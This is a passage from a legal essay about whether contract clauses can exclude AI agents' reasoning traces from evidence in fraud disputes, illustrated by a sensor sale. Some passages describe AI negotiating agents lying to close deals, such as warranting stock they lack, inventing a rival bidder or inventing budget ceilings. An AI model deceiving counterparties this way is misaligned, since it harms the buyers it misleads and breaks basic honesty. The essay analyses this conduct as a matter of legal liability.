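New York courts also enforce non-reliance clauses, but they check whether the clause covers the subject of the alleged lie. In *Danann Realty Corp. v. Harris* (1959), a company that agreed to buy the lease of a building accused the sellers of lying about the building's running costs and profits. The buyer had stated in the contract that it was not relying on any representations about those matters. New York's highest court held that "such a specific disclaimer" defeated the claim. A general statement that the buyer relied on nothing would have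 given the sellers weaker protection.

New York judges may also set aside a specific disclaimer when the facts were peculiarly within the other side's knowledge. The number of sensors in a supplier's warehouse seems a good example. But a commercial buyer often loses this argument if it could have demanded a warranty and didn't.

Texas courts consider how the parties reached an agreement as well as what they signed. In *Forest Oil v. McAllen* (2008), a rancher had settled a dispute with an oil company and later claimed that the company had lied about pollution on the ranch. The Texas Supreme Court enforced the rancher's promise that he had not relied on the company's statements. It noted that the parties had negotiated the terms and discussed the issue they later disputed. It also noted that they dealt at arm's length and knew about business, that the rancher had a lawyer, and that the language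 was clear.

Three years later, in *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential*, the same court considered a restaurant lease. The tenants said the landlord's manager had assured them that the building had no problems, when it had a persistent sewer gas smell that had troubled the previous restaurant. In the lease, they had acknowledged that the landlord had made no representations except those in the document. The court treated this as an ordinary merger clause and let the fraud claim go ahead. It reasoned that stating that nobody made a promise is different from giving up the right to say you relied on one.

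The tenants' acknowledgement closely resembles the one that defeated the Feeneys. A national supplier that copied the Feeneys' wording might be protected in Delaware but not in Texas. The supplier would do better to have the buyer state both that nobody made outside representations and that the buyer relied on none.

Some American courts give these clauses little effect even when they are explicit. Strine lists decisions that lean this way from states including Massachusetts, South Carolina and Kansas, but he complains that many of them don't distinguish a merger clause from a promise not to rely. In 1987, an Arizona court let a buyer sue over a statement about zoning even though the buyer had agreed in writing that it was not relying on any such statement.

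Under English law, too, if parties agree that neither relied on the other's statements, a court will generally hold them to that, even if one of them did. But under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation must be reasonable. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems at some warehouses, then learned about asbestos and did not correct its answer. The tenant had acknowledged in the lease that it did not rely on any statement by the landlord.

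The landlord argued that the clause was a simple statement of fact and so excluded nothing. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because without the clause the landlord would have been liable. It also found the clause unreasonable, since tenants ask such questions in order to rely on the answers, and the clause would have made the answers worthless. If a supplier's agent answered detailed questions about stock, the same reasoning would count against a clause that made those answers meaningless. Hoffman's (c) would be easier to defend as reasonable, because a buyer needs to know why the other side's agent agreed to a price less than it needs to know what is in the warehouse.

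### Nobody relied on the trace

All of these cases involve statements one side made to the other to win a deal, but the supplier never sent the buyer its trace. The buyer sees it, if at all, months later in discovery. The buyer can therefore truthfully state that it did not rely on the trace without weakening its fraud claim.

In the warehouse example, the buyer relied on the supplier's false message. The trace, which records 4,000 units, helps to prove only that the supplier's side had the true figure when its agent sent the false one. A promise not to rely on the message would defeat the buyer's claim, but a promise not to rely on the trace would leave every element of the claim in place.

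An exclusion of evidence works in the opposite way. The buyer can still say that it believed the message, but it loses the best proof of what the supplier knew. In *SwervePay*, the sellers did not rely on the investors' private emails because they did not know the emails existed. Disclaiming reliance on the investors' internal correspondence would therefore not have changed the result. But if the sellers had agreed that no court could look at that correspondence, they would have had a false number and little evidence that it was worse than a careless estimate.

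The Johnson & Johnson case depended on similar evidence. The company argued that it honestly believed in the milestone, and its internal analyses still gave the milestone an 85% chance. It lost because the record also showed that the deal team knew about the death and the inspection and was recalculating the milestone's value. LeGrow added that a plaintiff may not have to prove what the speaker personally believed if the company knew the truth or was reckless about it. An AI agent's trace and tool logs could provide the same kind of evidence as those briefings.

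Strine's arguments for enforcing non-reliance clauses therefore don't transfer well to an evidence waiver. The "Double Liar" argument doesn't apply, because a buyer that promised not to use the trace and then asks for it is breaking a promise but hasn't lied. The broken promise may still be reason enough to refuse. The argument from price is also weaker. A buyer that disclaims outside statements knows what those statements were, so it can ask for a warranty on anything important or offer less money. But a buyer can't value a trace that it has never seen and that may not exist yet when it signs.

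Excluding an agent's reasoning trace is a strange way to guard against judicial error, at least when the trace records a plain fact such as a stock figure and the dispute is about whether the supplier had that figure. Strine thought courts often misjudge what people in business knew or intended, and he gave this as a reason to limit fraud liability to proven lies. Someone who fears that jurors will misread an agent's tentative reasoning as a confession could cite him. But he responded to the risk by requiring better proof of knowledge, and excluding the trace removes proof.

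The evidence waiver would also matter most in the cases where the Delaware courts are least willing to let parties escape liability. If a contract caps damages as ABRY's did, the buyer gets past the cap only by proving that the supplier knew its warranty was false, not just that it was careless or reckless. A supplier that could exclude all records of what its side knew would have nearly the protection that Strine refused to allow. Hoffman's sketch avoids this by making an exception for fraud, but a less careful drafter might omit it and cite the non-reliance cases as authority.

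In English law, where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding a liability, it also stops the business from getting the same result by restricting the rules of evidence. American law has no general rule like this, but an American judge could adopt the same reasoning.

A disclaimer of explanations could matter to a fraud claim in one situation, when the reason a supplier's agent gives during the negotiation includes a false statement about stock, such as "we can accept that date because all 10,000 units are in our warehouse." Because the statement explains why the agent accepted a term, (c) covers it. Without the fraud exception, the supplier could argue that the buyer had promised not to rely on it. Drafters could avoid this by limiting (c) to the agent's reasons and stating that it does not apply to facts about the goods.

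### When the buyer's agent did the relying

In a sale between two agents, the buyer's agent read the message about the warehouse and placed the order, and no human at the buyer may have seen the message. If the order includes a statement that "the buyer" relied on nothing outside it, the buyer might later argue that the statement was true of its staff and did not apply to its software.

This argument will probably fail. Companies can only act through others, and in ABRY, Strine was willing at an early stage of the case to treat the knowledge of one Providence executive as the knowledge of the whole group. If a supplier has to answer for what its agent knew, a buyer can hardly disown what its own agent believed. The courts that enforce these clauses also accept that the buyer may well have relied on outside statements, and hold it to its promise anyway. A cautious supplier would still add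 "and neither did any person or automated system acting for it", since judges in this area demand clarity and the extra words do no harm.

The buyer has a better argument about how it came to make the promise. Strine wrote about sophisticated firms that negotiated their contracts and could have walked away, and he distinguished older decisions that had protected less experienced parties from boilerplate. A purchasing agent that simply accepts a supplier's standard terms has not negotiated them. Under the Texas approach in *Forest Oil*, the lack of a lawyer and of any discussion would weaken the supplier's case, though the buyer's general business experience would strengthen it.

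Companies that trade regularly can deal with this by having their lawyers sign a master agreement, under which the agents later place orders. The buyer then promises not to rely on statements that an agent has not yet made. There is some precedent for this in *RAA Management v. Savage Sports* (2012), where a potential bidder for a company signed a confidentiality agreement before starting its investigation, and agreed that it would have no claim over the accuracy of the information it received. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced that promise even though the bidder alleged deliberate lies. But the bidder had expected to sign a full contract, with warranties, before buying anything. Two agents trading under a master agreement may never sign such a contract, so the buyer's lawyers would need to get the warranties into the master agreement itself.

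Even if no clause bars the claim, the buyer must prove that its agent relied on the message, and it may want to use its own agent's trace as evidence. A line such as "supplier confirms full stock, proceed" would help, though such text may not faithfully reflect why the agent acted. An expert could also rerun the negotiation without the message to see whether the agent still places the order.

Reliance must also be justified, and the supplier might argue that a competent agent would have checked the stock before ordering. That argument has become harder to win in Delaware when the false statement is in the contract. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms That Imperfect Due Diligence Does Not Bar Contractual Fraud Claims* (2026) reports that in July the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on this point for the buyers of a car-parts maker, whom a lower court had found "willfully blind" to the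 falsity of the seller's contractual statements.

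## Does the clause survive if a party or its agent lied?

In version two of the sensor deal, the signed order warrants that all 10,000 units are in stock, but the agent's trace records only 4,000. If the supplier knew the warranty was false, this is contractual fraud, meaning fraud by a statement in the contract itself. A promise not to rely on outside statements can't protect the supplier, because the false statement is in the order.

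The buyer could instead sue for breach of warranty, which requires no proof of what anybody knew. But suppliers often cap the damages a customer can recover for a breach. Suppose the cap is $40,000, and the shortage stops the buyer's assembly line for three weeks, costing the buyer $900,000. To recover more than the cap, the buyer has to prove fraud, so it needs evidence of what the supplier's side knew on 5 October.

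Even without the exception for fraud, Hoffman's waiver would probably let the buyer use the trace to show that a clear statement in the contract was untrue, because the buyer isn't trying to interpret the contract. The exception would matter much more in a clause as broad as the sketch's heading.

### A contract that ended every claim at closing

In *Online HealthNow, Inc. v. CIP OCL Investments, LLC* (2021), Vice Chancellor Slights of Delaware's Court of Chancery considered an extreme attempt to block fraud claims. Bertelsmann, a media company, had agreed in 2018 to pay a base price of $525 million for a business that sold continuing-education courses to professionals. The seller belonged to CIP Capital, a private equity firm.

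The business used software to add sales tax to its orders, but it had entered tax codes for only about 400 of its roughly 9,000 products. According to Bertelsmann, the business took in more than $300 million between 2014 and June 2018 and paid about $168,000 in sales and use tax. The sellers had shown the problem to another bidder, which estimated the unpaid tax at $8 million to $9 million and wanted either a lower price or at least $15 million held in reserve. The sellers turned that bidder down and gave Bertelsmann a different set of documents. The contract warranted that the tax returns were correct and that there were no undisclosed liabilities.

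Under the contract, every warranty also expired when the sale closed, and Bertelsmann could sue only the named parties, which did not include CIP Capital. Together, these terms would have ended every claim before Bertelsmann could look through the company's files.

Slights refused to dismiss the fraud claim. He had to assume that Bertelsmann's allegations were true, and on that assumption the sellers were using a contract they knew to be fraudulent to escape a claim about the same fraud. The fraud claim also survived against CIP Capital, because Bertelsmann alleged that the firm knew about the false statements and helped to bring them about. But the claim for breach of warranty expired at closing, as the contract provided.

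Slights describes four things a seller can try to limit: what the buyer relied on, when it can sue, whom it can sue and how much it can recover. An exclusion clause limits how the buyer can prove its case. If the clause left the buyer with no way to prove a lie in the contract, it should fail for the same reason.

A supplier could argue that its clause is milder because the buyer can still question warehouse staff and obtain shipping records. Slights said that limits on liability work "when used in measured doses". In 2008 another Delaware court enforced a six-month contractual time limit against a fraud claim, reasoning that the buyer had a reasonable opportunity to find the false statements. Slights doubted that decision, but a judge who followed it might accept a clause that excluded reasoning traces but left the stock logs available.

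### Fraud and the parol evidence rule in California

California law reaches a similar result through the parol evidence rule, which makes a written contract the exclusive evidence of what the parties agreed. The rule has an exception for fraud. In 1935 the state's highest court narrowed the exception, so that a party could not prove fraud with a promise that contradicted the written terms.

The California Supreme Court abandoned that restriction in *Riverisland Cold Storage, Inc. v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013). Borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans signed a new agreement with the lender. According to Past Paper Hero, a study site, they alleged that a loan officer had promised them two more years in return for two ranches as extra security. The written agreement gave them three months and covered eight parcels of land. The trial court applied the 1935 restriction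 and ruled for the lender. In overruling the restriction, the Supreme Court repeated that the parol evidence rule was never meant as "a shield to prevent the proof of fraud", as Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast January 14, 2013* (2013) reports. Jones Day's *California Supreme Court Allows Parol Evidence to Prove Fraud* (2013) says the decision brought California into line with most states, and predicts that businesses will find it harder to have fraud cases dismissed early.

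The sensor buyer is in a better position than those borrowers because the written warranty supports its claim. It needs outside evidence only to show that the warranty was false and that the supplier knew. The supplier could argue that *Riverisland* concerned a general rule of law, whereas this buyer agreed not to use certain records. That difference is real but probably not decisive. If the legal rule protecting written contracts has an exception for fraud, there is little apparent reason why a supplier's clause should give stronger protection.

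### Deliberate lies and reckless ones

Recklessness is enough for fraud at common law, but the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Bracket Holdings Corp.* (2021) that parties can agree to a narrower definition of fraud.

A subsidiary of Express Scripts sold three pharmaceutical research businesses to Bracket, a company that a private equity fund had formed to buy them. The contract limited Bracket's remedy for false warranties to a claim on an insurance policy, unless the seller had committed "deliberate" fraud. According to Hogan Lovells' *Quarterly Corporate and M&A Decisions Update* (2021), the trial judge told the jury that recklessness was enough, and the jury awarded Bracket $82.1 million. The Supreme Court reversed. In a passage that Snell & Wilmer quote, it distinguished a deliberate state of mind from a reckless one.

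Hoffman's exception doesn't define fraud, so a Delaware court would probably read it to include recklessness. The exception lists intentional misrepresentation separately, which supports this reading, because "fraud" would add very little if it covered only deliberate lies. Weil's *Delaware Declares That Deliberate Fraud Is Indeed Something Completely Different Than Reckless* warns sellers against leaving fraud undefined in such exceptions, and advises limiting them to deliberate lies that the seller itself tells in the contract. A supplier with good lawyers would probably narrow Hoffman's exception in the same way.

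This works well enough as a limit on damages but badly as a limit on evidence, because nobody can tell what kind of false statement the supplier made without seeing the records. If the trace reads "4,000 on hand, buyer needs 10,000, confirm 10,000 to close", the agent appears to have lied. If it reads "4,000 on hand, 6,000 arriving on 12 October, so 10,000 available", the agent may only have interpreted "in stock" loosely. A judge would therefore have to read the trace to decide whether the clause permits its disclosure.

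The supplier would want the judge to see the second trace. But the exception covers material that a party offers to "prove" fraud and doesn't mention disproving it, and the waiver bars the supplier from using the trace to interpret "in stock". A court would presumably let both sides use the same document. The drafter could remove the doubt by adding "or disprove".

### How a buyer proves that someone lied

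Fraud cases rarely include a confession. In *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith*, Justice Griffiths (2026) reviewed the evidence against Michael Smith, who had sold his car-parts company for $100 million. Before the sale, two of his largest customers told him they would buy fewer parts. One of these changes alone would cost the company more than $4 million in revenue the following year. Smith nevertheless warranted that he knew of no such changes.

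He had persuaded one customer to take the lower volumes out of a draft contract, and had promised the customer a $300,000 rebate. He paid the rebate through an overseas affiliate to keep it off the company's books. When an employee drafted an email to the buyers with the customer's letter attached, Smith removed the letter. He also threw his work phone in the trash. The day after closing, the buyers learned that they were losing much of the business. They soon defaulted on a loan and put in another $37 million to keep the company going.

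Smith argued that the buyers should have to prove fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, partly because an accusation of fraud carries a stigma and partly because courts usually have to infer fraud from circumstances. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the ordinary civil standard, which required the buyers to show only that fraud was more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities" in English law). The court upheld the finding that Smith meant to deceive, and sent the case back for the trial judge to assess damages. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of Mayer Brown observe in *Are Hints Disclosures?* that even if each of Smith's acts had an innocent explanation, the pattern suggested an intention to defraud.

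Under this standard, agents' records could be very good evidence. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* doubts that data logs or plain-language explanations will meet legal standards of proof, but that seems too pessimistic for a civil fraud case. A timestamped stock query returning 4,000 units, followed minutes later by a signed warranty of 10,000, is more direct evidence than much of what the court had in *Paragon*.

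But the sensor buyer may have little other evidence. Smith's deception took weeks and involved an employee, a customer and a foreign affiliate, so it left evidence in several places. An AI sales agent can read one number and write another within seconds, without emailing a colleague or paying anyone to keep quiet. If the clause excludes the trace and the logs, it could exclude nearly all the evidence of what the supplier's side knew.

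### Whose knowledge counts when only the agent had both facts?

Some human at the supplier would usually have known about the shortage. A warehouse employee probably counted the 4,000 sensors and entered the number in the database. A sales manager allowed the agent to give stock warranties. But neither knew about this order, and only the agent had both the stock figure and the warranty in front of it.

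In *Online HealthNow*, Slights attributed to the companies what their officers and investment managers allegedly knew about the tax problem. If a court extended that rule to a sales agent built on a language model, it would treat the supplier as having known that it had only 4,000 units.

Gervais and Nay come close to this position. Principals are generally responsible for misrepresentations their agents make within the scope of their authority, and Gervais and Nay regard the invented budget ceilings in their experiment as a predictable result of letting software pursue a goal.

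This rule leaves a gap when applied to fraud. When a human salesperson lies, the salesperson commits fraud and the employer is liable for it. A program can't commit fraud itself, so it is not obvious that there is any fraud for the supplier to be liable for. The supplier is still bound by the warranty, but that doesn't mean the supplier knew it was false.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions. They say courts can either ascribe an intention to the program or hold the people responsible for it to a standard of reasonable behaviour. If the court ascribes an intention, the sensor buyer may be able to prove fraud. If it asks only whether the supplier behaved reasonably, the buyer may prove negligence, but that would not normally let the buyer recover more than the cap on damages or fit an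 exception for fraud.

Gervais and Nay think courts should ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular legal rule. This approach makes sense for version two because fraud law protects people who act on false statements of fact, and the buyer is equally misled whether a person or a program had the true figure and gave the false one. A court could therefore attribute the agent's information to the supplier without deciding whether software has a mind.

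It should still distinguish a lie from a glitch, and rerunning the sale with the same stock figure would help. If the agent claimed 10,000 units in 95 of 100 runs, the claim probably wouldn't be due to chance, and the supplier's instructions would deserve a close look. If it made the claim in only two runs, the false warranty would be much more likely to be an accident.

### Was the supplier reckless to use the agent?

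A court that refused to ascribe knowledge to software could instead consider what the people who deployed it knew. Gervais and Nay make this argument about criminal law, where recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They argue that companies deploying agents can less plausibly claim ignorance as evidence accumulates that agents invent facts to close deals.

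Civil fraud requires indifference to whether the specific statement is true. The buyer would have a strong case if the supplier's tests had shown the agent overstating stock and the supplier still let it sign warranties without an automatic check against the database. The case would be weak if the supplier had tested the agent carefully and this was the first false warranty in 5,000 orders.

A known error rate is a harder case. A supplier that expects 1% of its stock warranties to be false knows that about 50 of those 5,000 customers will receive a false statement, but not which ones. It seems fair to call every false warranty reckless if a simple comparison with the stock database would have caught the errors, but it would be harsh if they were difficult to prevent.

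A supplier also can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding finding out. Gervais and Nay suggest that refusing to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting could support a finding of wilful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge. The test is demanding, as *Paragon* shows, though the court there applied it to the buyers. A wilfully blind party believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A sales manager who never reads the agent's logs probably doesn't meet this definition, but one who switches off an alert because it keeps flagging the agent's false stock figures might.

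To prove recklessness, the buyer would look more to test results, other customers' complaints and the agent's configuration than to the trace from a single sale. Hoffman's list of excluded material includes prompts and configurations but not test results or complaints. A broad clause without a fraud exception could therefore hide both what information the agent had and how carelessly the supplier had set it up.

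### Can a supplier disown its agent's lie?

English law doesn't let a party exclude liability for its own fraud in persuading someone to sign a contract. In *HIH v. Chase* (2003), the House of Lords considered whether a party could exclude liability for fraud by its agent. Humphreys & Co.'s *Insurance contracts* explains that Chase, a bank, had bought insurance for film financing. Chase knew little about films and left the negotiations to brokers. The insurer later refused to pay, alleging that the brokers had fraudulently or negligently misled it. The case came to court on preliminary questions of law, so nobody had proved any fraud.

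Chase relied on a clause that included the words "no liability of any nature". *New HL Case* (Neyers, 2003), a summary from the same month, reports that three of the judges thought a clause might be able to exclude liability for an agent's fraud, but that these words did not. A fourth judge, Lord Hobhouse, thought no wording could. New York courts had thought the words in Chase's clause were enough.

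An English supplier would need to say openly that it accepts no liability for fraud by its AI agents, and even then a court might refuse to enforce the term. A human buyer would probably object to the term, though an AI purchasing agent might accept it with the other standard terms. The court would also have to decide whether software is an agent in the legal sense. If it is only the supplier's tool, the warranty is the supplier's own statement, and whether it is fraudulent depends on what people at the supplier knew.

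In Delaware, a supplier could compare itself to the seller in ABRY, but its sales agent is much closer to an employee than to another company's management. ABRY lets the seller of a company leave the buyer with the risk of lies by the company's managers, as long as the seller doesn't know about the lies. The supplier could say that it, too, knew nothing and was only passing on what its agent reported. But the managers in ABRY ran a separate business that gave its own warranties, and the seller was only the owner. The sales agent speaks only for the supplier.

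Suppose a supplier's clause was enforceable and admitted AI agents' records only to prove a deliberate lie by a human. If a salesperson checked the database, saw 4,000 and typed 10,000, the supplier could owe the full $900,000, and the buyer could use the records to prove the lie. If an AI agent did the same, the supplier would owe at most $40,000 and the buyer could not use the records, even though the buyer's loss would be identical. The supplier would therefore have a good reason to let AI agents make its riskiest promises and to discourage employees from checking them.

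One can reasonably argue that the largest awards should be restricted to cases of human dishonesty. Strine saw a moral difference between a lie and an unintentional misstatement, and a supplier that tested its agent carefully has not obviously lied when the agent produces one false sentence. The buyer also still has its capped claim for breach of warranty. But this argument is about damages, so it gives the supplier no good reason to withhold the records that would show whether a human had told the agent to exaggerate.

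### Finding the fraud without the trace

To use the fraud exception, a buyer must first allege fraud, and courts require more detail for fraud than for most other claims. Delaware's rules, like the federal rule, require the buyer to state the circumstances "with particularity". Slights lists these as the time, place and content of the false statement, who made it, and what that person gained. The buyer can allege knowledge and intent generally, because a plaintiff can't be expected to know what was in the other side's mind.

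The buyer must still support the allegation of knowledge with some facts. As Griffiths explains in *Paragon*, the complaint must allow a judge to infer that the truth was knowable and that the defendant was in a position to know it.

In version two, the buyer could probably do this without the trace. The false statement is in a signed, dated order, and the supplier gained a $400,000 sale. If only 4,000 sensors arrive on time and the date codes on the other 6,000 show that the factory made them after 5 October, the warranty was false. A supplier is in a position to know what is in its own warehouse. These facts should be enough to survive a motion to dismiss and reach discovery, where the buyer would get the trace under the exception.

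The buyer would then need the agent's records to win. Date codes prove that the warranty was false, but not that the supplier knew. The supplier could reply that its database had wrongly shown 10,000 units. The log of the stock query would show whether it had, and the trace might show how the agent used that figure.

The sketch's exception keeps records discoverable to the extent that a party "offered" them to prove fraud, but a buyer can't offer a document it has never seen. A supplier might argue that the buyer must first identify a particular passage. A sensible judge would reject this, since it would make the exception useless in discovery. "Sought or offered" would be better wording.

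The exception helps less when the buyer doesn't yet suspect fraud. Suppose the supplier's agent had falsely told the buyer that it had another customer who would pay $42 for the sensors, and the buyer raised its offer to $40. The sensors arrive in good condition, so nothing the buyer can see would reveal the lie, and the only record of it may be in the supplier's trace.

Even without the clause, most buyers in this position would never sue and so would never reach discovery. The clause makes a difference when the buyer sues over something else. In version one, the buyer might request the trace to interpret "end of quarter" and find a line about inventing a rival customer. Hoffman's waiver would bar that request.

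Bertelsmann found the fraud against it in much this way. It first disputed accounting adjustments, claiming $17.68 million under the contract's process for settling the final price, and believed the sellers were negotiating in good faith. It concluded that the errors were deliberate only later, as it read the company's internal communications and accounts, which it could see because it now owned the company. An ordinary customer never gets that access, so discovery in a routine dispute may be its only chance to learn of a fraud.

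The exception therefore keeps the records available in many serious disputes over false warranties, because missing or defective goods eventually reveal that the supplier's promise was false. It is much weaker for lies that the goods can't reveal. Gervais and Nay's experiment suggests that agents may tell quite a few of these, though some, such as an invented budget ceiling, are bluffs that negotiators expect and a court might not call fraud.

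Hoffman's sketch doesn't specify how much a buyer must show before the exception applies. An accusation alone shouldn't be enough, because disappointed buyers would routinely add one to their complaints, but requiring proof of fraud first would make the exception useless. The best threshold is probably the one courts already use, a detailed fraud claim that survives a motion to dismiss. Under that threshold, the buyer would get the trace in version two but probably not in version one, where the supplier's agent only kept quiet.

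## Who can still demand the records despite the clause?

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Hoffman's evidence waiver begins "As between the parties", and in the sensor deal the parties are the buyer and the supplier. A prosecutor, a regulator or a factory worker injured by a faulty sensor did not sign the contract, so the clause does not stop any of them from asking for the supplier's trace. The law often releases consumers even from terms they did accept. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), observes that when businesses and AI vendors divide responsibility by contract, the terms "do not bind consumers or regulators".

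Some parties that didn't sign the contract are still bound by the clause. If the buyer's insurer pays for a stopped assembly line and then sues the supplier to recover the money, it takes over the buyer's promises along with the buyer's claim. The same is true of a company that buys the claim.

Many people could obtain the supplier's record of the agent's reasoning if it still exists, but very few laws would require the supplier to keep it.

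### Regulators and prosecutors

In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing for money on his behalf. Eric Baker, a grill operator, had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with the restaurant chain, which fired him after he had a seizure at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, then sued the chain in court. The Court reasoned that the agency had never signed Baker's agreement, and a contract "cannot bind a nonparty". The case concerned arbitration, but the reasoning applies equally to a promise about evidence.

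Agencies can often demand records before they sue anyone. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive business practices, can order a company to produce documents and answer written questions. Since 1950 the Supreme Court has allowed such inquiries even when an agency only wants to be sure that a company is obeying the law. Grand juries, which decide whether to bring federal criminal charges, have similarly broad powers to demand records. A company can object that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome, but it can't refuse on the ground that its customer promised not to ask for the same material.

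In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood, two lawyers who work on automated transactions, suggest that state attorneys general might investigate if agents' mistakes harm customers often or badly enough. A single late delivery of sensors would not interest them, but they might take an interest if the supplier's agent had given 300 customers the same false stock figure.

Hoffman's exception for subpoenas and orders is awkwardly worded because it covers only those that "a court or tribunal declines to limit". Read literally, an agency's demand qualifies only after the supplier has asked a court to narrow it and been refused. This wording wouldn't limit the agency, but the supplier's lawyers might wonder whether the supplier had a duty to the buyer to contest the demand.

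The supplier could probably give its agent's reasoning records to the Federal Trade Commission voluntarily without breaking the contract. In the waiver, each side gives up its own right to demand and use agents' records, but neither promises to keep its own records secret. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding that nothing in the clause restricts disclosure to a public authority. Adding a duty of secrecy would be unwise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

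An investigation could also help the buyer indirectly. If a regulator learned from the trace that the rival customer was invented and described the lie in a public complaint, the buyer could allege fraud and use Hoffman's exception to get the record. But regulators keep many investigation files confidential and will never investigate most small lies.

### Injured people who signed nothing

People outside a contract already sue over what AI systems do. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Even if Workday and an employer agreed never to use the tool's records in a dispute, a rejected applicant could still request them.

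The same applies if one of the sensors fails inside an industrial press and injures the operator. The operator can sue the supplier and use ordinary discovery, and can also obtain the buyer's records by subpoena, even if the buyer is not a defendant. The negotiation trace may not matter much in a case about a faulty part, unless it shows, say, that the supplier's agent had information that the buyer wanted the sensors for presses and that the data sheet advised against this use.

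A recent California law makes records of what people did more important in such cases. PYMNTS reports that AB 316 took effect in January 2026 and that anyone sued over an AI system they built, altered or deployed can no longer defend themselves by blaming the AI. A defendant that can't blame its agent has more reason to show how carefully its staff instructed and tested it, and the injured person has more reason to look for careless instructions.

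### Consumers can escape terms they accepted

Hoffman's waiver closely resembles a type of term that EU consumer law lists as potentially unfair. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's annex of terms that may be unfair includes those "unduly restricting the evidence available" to the consumer. Britain kept the same item in its Consumer Rights Act 2015.

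The list is only indicative, so a court would still have to decide whether a particular restriction went too far. A shop could reasonably defend a term that excluded explanations its agent composed after the dispute began, because such explanations are unreliable. It would have more trouble defending one that excluded the customer's own instructions.

A European consumer would also need the trace less in a dispute like version one. If a written term in a consumer contract is ambiguous, the directive generally gives the consumer the more favourable reading. A consumer who had ordered for "end of quarter" could therefore win without showing what the shop's agent had noticed. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't help the company buying 10,000 sensors.

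The United States has no comparable list. Consumers there rely mainly on unconscionability, for which courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and unfairly one-sided terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a suggestion that disclaimers putting all responsibility for an agent's purchases on the user might fail this test. An evidence waiver is less obviously one-sided because it binds both parties, but the consumer gives up much more, since the shop or its software provider holds nearly all the records. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code also requires courts to let the parties present evidence about a challenged term's commercial setting, purpose and effect, so a shop could not use its clause to keep out evidence about whether the clause was fair.

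Arbitration weakens this protection. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped California from applying one of its unconscionability rules to consumer arbitration agreements. The Court gave a second example of a rule that federal law would not allow, in which a state refuses to enforce such agreements because they lack judge-supervised discovery. A company that sends its customers to arbitration may therefore be able to restrict their access to evidence more than one that lets them sue in court.

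Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, contracts can't remove the right to cancel certain mistaken purchases. Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) of the act as covering a customer whose own shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.

That reading may be too generous, because the section covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It clearly protects a shopper who types 100 into a store's chatbot by mistake, but less clearly protects one whose own agent made the mistake. The shopper must also give prompt notice and must not have used the mugs.

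To use this right, the shopper needs to show what the store's software displayed and whether it asked for confirmation. Records of these facts are provenance records, and Hoffman's exception for contracts that are voidable on grounds the parties can't waive would admit them. But the act does not require the store to save a copy of the checkout screen for this purpose.

### The EU's new product liability law

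The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a stronger way to obtain records. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date, 9 December, would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, and was corrected in May 2026.

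Suppose the buyer makes home heaters with sensors that the supplier manufactured itself. A sensor fails, a heater overheats, and a fire destroys a tenant's furniture in Hamburg. The tenant sues the supplier and must prove that the sensor was defective, that the furniture was destroyed and that the defect caused the fire.

Under Article 9, a tenant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The supplier must then hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the supplier to present the material in an easily understandable form. If the supplier fails to disclose it, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the sensor was defective. The supplier can try to rebut this presumption under Article 10(5).

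The supplier could not rely on its clause with the buyer against the tenant, who never agreed to it. If the injured person did sign a contract, Article 15 prevents it from limiting or excluding the manufacturer's liability to them, but the article does not mention evidence. The maker of a household AI agent that had corrupted a family's photos might therefore argue that its customer had waived only the right to see the agent's trace. A court would probably reject this argument, because the waiver would remove both the right to disclosure and the presumption that enforces it.

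A trace would matter most when the agent itself is the defective product, as in the photo case, because its reasoning could help to show whether it misread an instruction or ignored a warning. The trace of a negotiation over sensors would usually matter less. It could still show that the supplier's side knew the sensors would go into heaters, which is relevant because courts consider a product's foreseeable use when they decide whether it was safe enough.

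The disclosure rule has a gap where companies keep few records. A supplier that never saved the trace doesn't have it "at its disposal", so the court might not be able to presume a defect from the failure to disclose it. The same may apply to a company that holds only an encrypted copy, unless a court decides that the company could get the readable version from its provider. Even without the records, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both under Article 10(4) if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

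None of this would help the sensor buyer recover the $900,000 it lost when its assembly line stopped. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

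### Where the directive is in force

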